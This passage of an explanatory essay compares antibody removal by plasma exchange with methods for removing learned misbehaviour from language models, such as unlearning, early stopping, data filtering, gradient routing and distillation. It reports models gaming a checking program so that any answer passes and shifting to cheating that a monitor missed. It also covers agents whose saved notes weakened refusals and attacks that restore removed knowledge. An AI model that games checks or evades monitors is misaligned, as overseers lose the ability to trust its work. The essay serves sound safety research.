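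Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. When they gave an attacker the weights, an automated prompt search restored much of the misbehaviour in two of the three models. Further training has restored knowledge that unlearning had only hidden, and it could plausibly restore a trait hidden behind a deleted token.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves inoculation to midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the final fine-tuning. After later training on risky advice, 17% of answers on other subjects were misaligned, compared with 41% without this step. Ordinary inoculation worked about as well on other subjects and better on the subject of the training data.

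### Stopping early and training more slowly

The simplest method is to train less. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested whether models learn a narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code, to see how much of the change came from the security flaws. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings, including one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, and another AI model scored the completions.

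Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others became misaligned in one run. For each of these seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last saved version of the model that was no more misaligned than its secure-code copy. These versions had learned 93% of the task on average. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, had learned at least 93% after eight of 40 steps. In the two worst cases, stopping in time meant giving up 13% and 25% of the task.

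A saved version counted as safe if it showed no statistically significant difference from the secure-code copy, a test that could miss slight misalignment. One early-stopped model, Qwen3-235B, also misbehaved nearly as much as the fully trained version when given hostile prompts.

Customers who fine-tune a model through a company's service often cannot inspect it partway through training. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore reduced GPT-4o's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, to 3% of its default. Misalignment fell by 76.5%, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. They tried only one reduced rate, so another may work better.

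Neither measure changes the data, and both depend on the task being easier to learn than the misbehaviour. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, typically less than halfway through training. None could learn 90% of the task while staying aligned, although stopping early often prevented a separate decline in truthfulness. Bad medical advice is close to what a test of harmful behaviour measures. The same may be true of the bad legal and financial advice in the BLOCK-EM experiments, so early stopping probably could not replace blocking there.

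### Filtering the pretraining data

A model cannot learn from text that is not in its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text relevant to biological weapons before pretraining, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A list of suspect terms flagged documents, and a classifier selected which of those to remove. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training, and the models were no worse at unrelated tasks.

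This protection did not have to remain active. The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. That was more than ten times better than existing methods applied after pretraining. In Deeb and Roger's tests of unlearning, by contrast, a few hundred questions brought back most of the hidden facts.

The filter could not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or that it found with a search tool. It also has to run before the most expensive stage of training, so it cannot help a model that has already been trained. Filtering suits knowledge better than habits, because text about viruses has recognisable words, but no identifiable set of documents teaches a model to follow hints. OpenAI's trouble with goblins came from a reward as well as from text.

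### Confining the behaviour to weights that can be deleted

Filtering fails if it misses too many unwanted examples. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the unwanted examples in training but controls which weights they change. Developers set aside part of the network, let the examples labelled as unwanted update only that part, and delete it afterwards.

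The method can tolerate missed labels. Once the set-aside weights handle biology, for instance, an unlabelled biology text produces little training loss, so the other weights learn little from it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version by training a model on Wikipedia and deleting its knowledge of biology. When some labels were wrong, the method removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same reduction in other knowledge. The model needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to relearn biology as one treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations.

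*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reward hacking. Its method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new weights to a model, one of them removable. A monitor checks each attempt for cheating. Flagged attempts change only the removable set, at double strength, and all other attempts change both sets. The reward stays the same, so hiding cheating from the monitor earns the model no extra reward.

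In a toy example, a small model earned a reward for naming the colour of a banana, and a little more for adding a word such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor detected "actually" but not "indeed". When Ward and colleagues penalised the answers it flagged, the model learned to use "indeed" instead.

The same thing happened to Qwen3-8B in a more realistic exercise. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and return the expression with a program to check it. It could cheat by rewriting the check so that anything passes, which the monitor always detected, or by dropping the rule against reusing numbers, which the monitor never detected. With a penalty for flagged attempts, the model stopped the first kind of cheating but used the second in about 26% of attempts, so a developer relying on the monitor would have thought the problem was solved.

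With GRAFT, the model rewrote the check in up to 38% of attempts during training. After Ward and colleagues deleted the removable weights, cheating of every kind was close to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When they let every attempt update both sets of weights and then deleted the same ones, the model still cheated in roughly 22% of attempts. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting reduced cheating in this exercise but did not eliminate it, and the models solved fewer problems.

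GRAFT did less well in Africa and Holmes's experiments, where it also removed useful behaviour. They trained Gemma-4-31B on programs written to pass only the visible test. When later asked to write such programs, the model did so for 2.4% of problems after GRAFT and 73.7% after inoculation with a deleted token. But it solved only 32% of problems correctly after GRAFT, compared with 63% after inoculation. In some other experiments, training with GRAFT broke down.

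Deleting the weights leaves a model that does not produce the behaviour, but it does not correct the faulty reward. If the developers resume ordinary training with that reward, the model can learn to cheat again, whereas developers who have filtered a dataset can keep using it.

### Training a fresh model on the outputs of one that has unlearned

An existing model can also pass on its good behaviour without its hidden knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began with an ideal case. They trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material, until the two gave nearly the same outputs. A few steps of fine-tuning still brought the unwanted ability back, so matching the outputs had not removed it from the weights.

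They then trained a new model, starting from random weights, on the outputs of a model that had undergone unlearning. The new model learned to reproduce the behaviour in those outputs, but it did not gain the ability that remained in the old model's weights, because none of the outputs depended on it. This method, called distillation, had the same advantage in Kodama and colleagues' small networks.

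Starting from random weights takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues developed a compromise called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model by mixing random noise into its weights, then repairs it by training on the outputs of the undamaged version. More noise destroys more of the hidden ability but takes longer to repair. In tests with arithmetic and artificial language data, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% as much computing and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. UNDO also made unlearning more durable on questions about hazardous knowledge.

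Even at that setting, a model can learn the material again from new examples, just as a model that never had it could. The student model also copies whatever its teacher still does, so the unlearning must first have worked on the teacher's outputs. Subliminal learning is also a concern when student and teacher share their starting weights. A student with fresh random weights should be largely safe from this, but a noisy copy keeps part of the old weights, and it keeps more of them if the developers add less noise to save money.

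## Where the comparison between antibodies and learned behaviours fails

A developer who used plasma exchange as a guide would go wrong in at least six ways, some from being too pessimistic about models and others from being too optimistic.

### A stored model makes nothing

An antibody returns within weeks if nothing suppresses its production, but a model whose weights stay fixed does not regain a removed behaviour over time. Someone who trusted the comparison might keep treating such a model needlessly, or retest it after three months to see whether the removal had lasted. The retest could catch a fault that the first test missed, but the weights would not have changed. The closest medical case is Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune attack stops by itself and removal alone is enough.

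Many deployed models, however, work as agents that keep notes from one task to the next. The program around the model adds these notes, along with documents and earlier messages, to the model's context, which is the text it processes. This text can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight examples of reckless advice about money or extreme sports before other questions. A Gemini model gave misaligned answers 30 to 32 percentage points more often when the advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers than when it appeared as documents to consult. With documents the rate stayed below 1%, but adding a request to continue in the same style raised it to 68% for the financial advice. Several other models showed no difference between the two formats. Nobody had first removed this behaviour from the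 Gemini model, but a removed behaviour could presumably return the same way.

An agent can also, on its own, add material to its context that leads it to behave harmfully. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and write down strategies for later use. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the notes in its context. In another experiment, they gave seven leading models records of past sales, service, medical and financial cases. In more than 60% of cases, several of the models then chose actions that had earned good feedback before but harmed the user or the business. Without the records, the rate was zero. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a safety test for agents with memory, also reports a substantial drop in unsafe responses when researchers removed the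 memory.

Deleting the notes may not be enough if the weights hold the same information. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a loop called backflow, in which the model regenerates deleted content from its weights and the agent saves it again. This resembles antibody seeping back from the tissues, and it happens without any training. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines forgetting for the whole agent. The agent has forgotten something only if no permitted method of extracting it, whether through the weights, the memory or tools such as web search, recovers more than a little.

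A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, even to a model that never had it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) conclude in *UnUnlearning* that developers must keep filtering to stop a model from using forbidden knowledge, even if the removal was perfect.

Context and weights are also closer mathematically than they look. Suppose a layer multiplies its input a by the weights W, and extra text in the context changes that input by d. Then

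W(a + d) = (W + ΔW) a, with ΔW = W d aᵀ / |a|²

where aᵀ is a written as a row. The layer responds as if someone had made a simple change to its weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that a result of this kind holds for the blocks that make up language models. The change disappears with the text.

Some companies change a model's weights while it is in use. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how the company trains its coding model on customers' interactions and produces a new version every five hours. If a removed behaviour is only sure to stay away as long as nobody trains the model, that assurance lasts just a few hours for a product like this.

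### Copies, earlier versions and rebuilding

PEXIVAS enrolled 704 patients but could not settle whether plasma exchange has a modest benefit in vasculitis. Patients differ, and nobody can give one person both treatments. A developer can copy a misbehaving model, treat one copy, leave the other alone, then train both on the same data. The copies start out identical, which randomisation never achieves in people. Chance still affects the training, as Roe and colleagues' repeated runs showed, so a single pair of copies is not enough. Even so, a few inexpensive runs can settle more than someone used to the slow, ambiguous evidence in medicine would expect.

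People who rely on the comparison might also overlook the simplest treatment, which is to go back to a version of the model saved before the behaviour appeared. The nearest equivalent in medicine is probably CAR-T therapy, after which new B cells replace the old ones. Going back loses everything useful that the model has learned since. It also requires a saved version without the behaviour, and OpenAI's models had been mentioning goblins too often for several versions before anyone found the cause.

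Retraining a model without the unwanted data is more thorough but usually too expensive. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, left its largest dataset out of the relearning tests because training a comparison model from scratch would have cost too much.

### Someone else can retrain the model

Nobody tries to restore the autoantibodies that plasma exchange removes from a patient, but some people may try to restore a harmful behaviour that a developer has removed from a model. Once the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can download and train a copy, and the developer cannot recall it. Most people who do this have harmless purposes.

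A patient can continue taking a maintenance drug at home, but a copy of a model includes only what is in the weights, not the developer's output filter, reward penalty or inoculation prompt. A plan that relied on these continuing measures would therefore protect only the developer's own version. This is a strong argument for filtering the pretraining data, because the effect of filtering is in the weights.

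An opponent also changes what counts as a good result. Physicians mostly ask how a treatment does on average. Someone who wants a behaviour back has to succeed only once, and can search for the best way to do it. Deeb and Roger write the developer's problem as

U* = argmin over U of [ max over A of E(accuracy on V after attack A) ]

The developer picks the removal method U that leaves the least to recover, assuming the attacker then picks the best attack A. The facts are divided at random into groups T and V, and the attacker may use those in T. E is the average over these random divisions.

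They tried this on a model treated with RepNoise, a method intended to make harmful fine-tuning ineffective. After searching extensively over learning rates and training lengths, they reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model. A test at one standard setting might have made RepNoise look durable.

The attack can also work with very little data. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a case in which RMU had lowered a model's score on hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning the model on five examples of material it was supposed to keep brought the score back to 62.4%.

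None of this applies to a model whose developer keeps the weights secure and offers no fine-tuning. An opponent can then only type prompts.

### A behaviour can return because the model learned it again

An autoantibody that returns to a patient's blood months after plasma exchange was made by cells in that patient. But a model that has truly lost a behaviour can learn it again from new data, so the behaviour's return doesn't show that it survived somewhere in the model. The small networks in Kodama and colleagues' experiments regained an erased clause after every method of erasure when trained on that clause alone. This took a median of 7 passes through the data after gradient ascent and 17 after distillation. Whether 17 is a lot depends on how many passes a network that had never learned the clause would need.

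Training on new data can also teach a model more than researchers intend. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on questions about some of the invented authors used in many unlearning studies, then tested it on questions about the others. Accuracy rose significantly, although Phi-1.5 was released before the questions were and could not have known anything about the authors in the test. The questions evidently shared patterns that made the answers easier to guess. If the model had been through unlearning, the same rise would have looked like evidence of hidden knowledge.

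Even a prompt can supply answers to a model. Some attacks search for a string of 100 tokens that gets a model to answer questions it has supposedly forgotten. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry at most 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Specifying the right choices for 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes only about 1,430 bits. This does not show that the string contains the answers. But Feng and colleagues also deliberately overfitted a small model to a biology test, searched for a string that worked on it, and gave that string to the model as it was before overfitting, whose score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

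### The control: a model that never had the behaviour

To tell recovery from new learning, researchers need a control model that never had the behaviour and gets the same training. The experiment has four steps:

1. Save a copy of the model before it acquires the behaviour. This is the control.
2. Let the other copy acquire the behaviour, then remove it.
3. Test how often each copy shows the behaviour.
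4. Train both on the same examples, in the same order and with the same settings, and test them at several points along the way.

In an invented example, three removal methods each reduce a behaviour to 2% of answers, the same rate as in the control model. Researchers then train all four models on examples of the behaviour. The table shows the percentage of answers that show the behaviour.

| Model (invented numbers) | Before training | After 50 examples | After 1,000 examples |
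|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 | 6 | 62 |
| Method A | 2 | 41 | 66 |
| Method B | 2 | 7 | 61 |
| Method C | 2 | 2 | 18 |

The last column has to be read with the scores after 50 examples, because on its own it suggests that A and B both failed. After 50 examples, the control has gained 4 points, which is how much those examples teach a model that starts without the behaviour. The model treated with A has gained 39. The examples alone don't account for the other 35 points, and the most likely explanation is that A left much of the behaviour in the weights.

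The model treated with B has gained 5 percentage points. If the researchers used 200 test questions, each rate has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points, so this model is indistinguishable from the control. Its later rise to 61% comes from new learning.

The result for method C is harder to interpret, because the model treated with C learned the behaviour more slowly than a model that had never had it. The researchers should also apply C to a fresh copy of the control and train that copy on the behaviour. If the copy learns just as slowly, the resistance comes from the method itself, which might have taught a competing habit or damaged the model's ability to learn.

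In *UNO*, researchers made image generators forget one class of picture, then gave each generator 20 examples of that class and 50 training updates. With handwritten digits, all the unlearned models regained less than the control, a model retrained without the class, but with photographs of faces, all of them regained more. These were single runs, but they show that a result from one dataset may not hold for another.

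The comparison for hint-following is rougher. After training on 2,000 examples, most of them cheating, the original GPT-OSS-20B followed hints at two or three times the rate of the repaired models after 2,000 cheating examples, but the training settings may have differed.

Many real habits have no perfect control to compare against. GPT-OSS-20B already followed some hints before anyone taught it to cheat, so no version from before that training can show how a model without the habit would learn. The original model can only show whether the part of the habit that the training added is gone.

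### No test measures what is left in the weights

A laboratory can measure an autoantibody in units per millilitre, and a well-timed blood sample largely accounts for the antibody in the tissues. Researchers have no comparable unit for how much of a behaviour remains in a large model's weights, and they cannot read those weights the way Kodama and colleagues read their small networks.

Researchers instead report how often the behaviour appears in a test. A fall from 70% to 2% looks like the removal of 97% of something, and a reader with antibodies in mind will take it that way. Consider two more invented models, each of which copies a hint with probability

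p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s sums up everything in the model that favours copying or opposes it. One has s = −5 and the other s = −10, which makes the probabilities 0.7% and 0.005%. In 50 test questions, neither would probably copy once. If further training then raises s by 5 in both, the first model copies half the time and the second still only 0.7% of the time.

Even the visible rate depends on the test format. Feng and colleagues attacked an unlearned model with an optimised prompt and then tested it on biology questions. It got 53.9% right when they counted the letter from A to D with the highest probability as its answer, and 26.3% when it had to write out the answer.

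Probes, which Deeb and Roger discuss, are small classifiers that predict an answer from a model's activations, but they can also miss information the model still holds. They do poorly on models treated with RMU, yet people have extracted the hidden information from such models with carefully written prompts. The production equation requires a starting level, such as 15% of the antibody, and we have no such number for a behaviour in the weights.

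### Behaviours and abilities share weights

An antibody is separate from the cell that made it, so plasma exchange can remove it without touching the cell. In principle, a drug could also kill only the cells that make that antibody and leave all the others in place, though no such drug is in general use. A learned behaviour may not be separate from the rest of a model in this way, so even a very precise method might not be able to remove it without changing anything else.

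Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with animals. Suppose a model represents a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. A developer can delete the concept of a tiger, but its parts have to stay because the model needs them for cats and zebras. A user can then restore the concept by describing a big striped cat. Deleting "striped" as well would prevent this, but it would also damage the model's concept of a zebra.

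Unlearning can badly damage neighbouring knowledge. Lin and colleagues had models unlearn 5% of the questions in a set about invented authors, and scored answers by their word overlap with the correct ones. In Qwen3-8B, the strongest method lowered the score on the unwanted authors from 43.6% to 16.8%, but it lowered the score on the authors it was supposed to keep almost as much, from 43.4% to 19.1%. Another method lowered the score on the unwanted authors to 20.9% and did less damage to the rest, though their score still fell to 32.0%. In He and colleagues' smaller model, gradient ascent lowered hint-following to 0.6%, but also lowered accuracy on questions with hints to 0.7%.

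Shared weights also help explain why unrelated training can bring back removed knowledge. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for cases where wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap, reports this effect again. Gradient routing can give a behaviour its own weights, but developers have to set that up before the model learns the behaviour.

### What survives of the comparison

The best defence of the comparison is that it never depended on these details. Its point is that lowering the level of an antibody or a behaviour is a different task from changing what sets that level. For example, mentions of goblins became rarer after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but they returned in the next model. A developer who asked whether each remedy would outlast the next round of training would at least have known to check for this.

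This defence is sound, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to. It works best for a developer that trains version after version with overlapping data and rewards, because repeated training then restores the behaviour much as a patient's plasma cells replace antibodies. In a finished model with fixed weights and no memory, a change to the weights both lowers the level of the behaviour and changes what sets it, so the two tasks are no longer separate. In a published model, the level depends on whoever trains it next.

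A bath with the tap running illustrates the distinction between removing something and stopping its source just as well as antibodies do. Plasma exchange adds details such as half-lives, dosing schedules and trial results, but almost none of these carry over to AI systems. The antibodies held in tissue are a partial exception, because they suggest looking for material that the first measurement misses. Deeb and Roger found such material in models, but their evidence does not depend on the comparison with plasma exchange.
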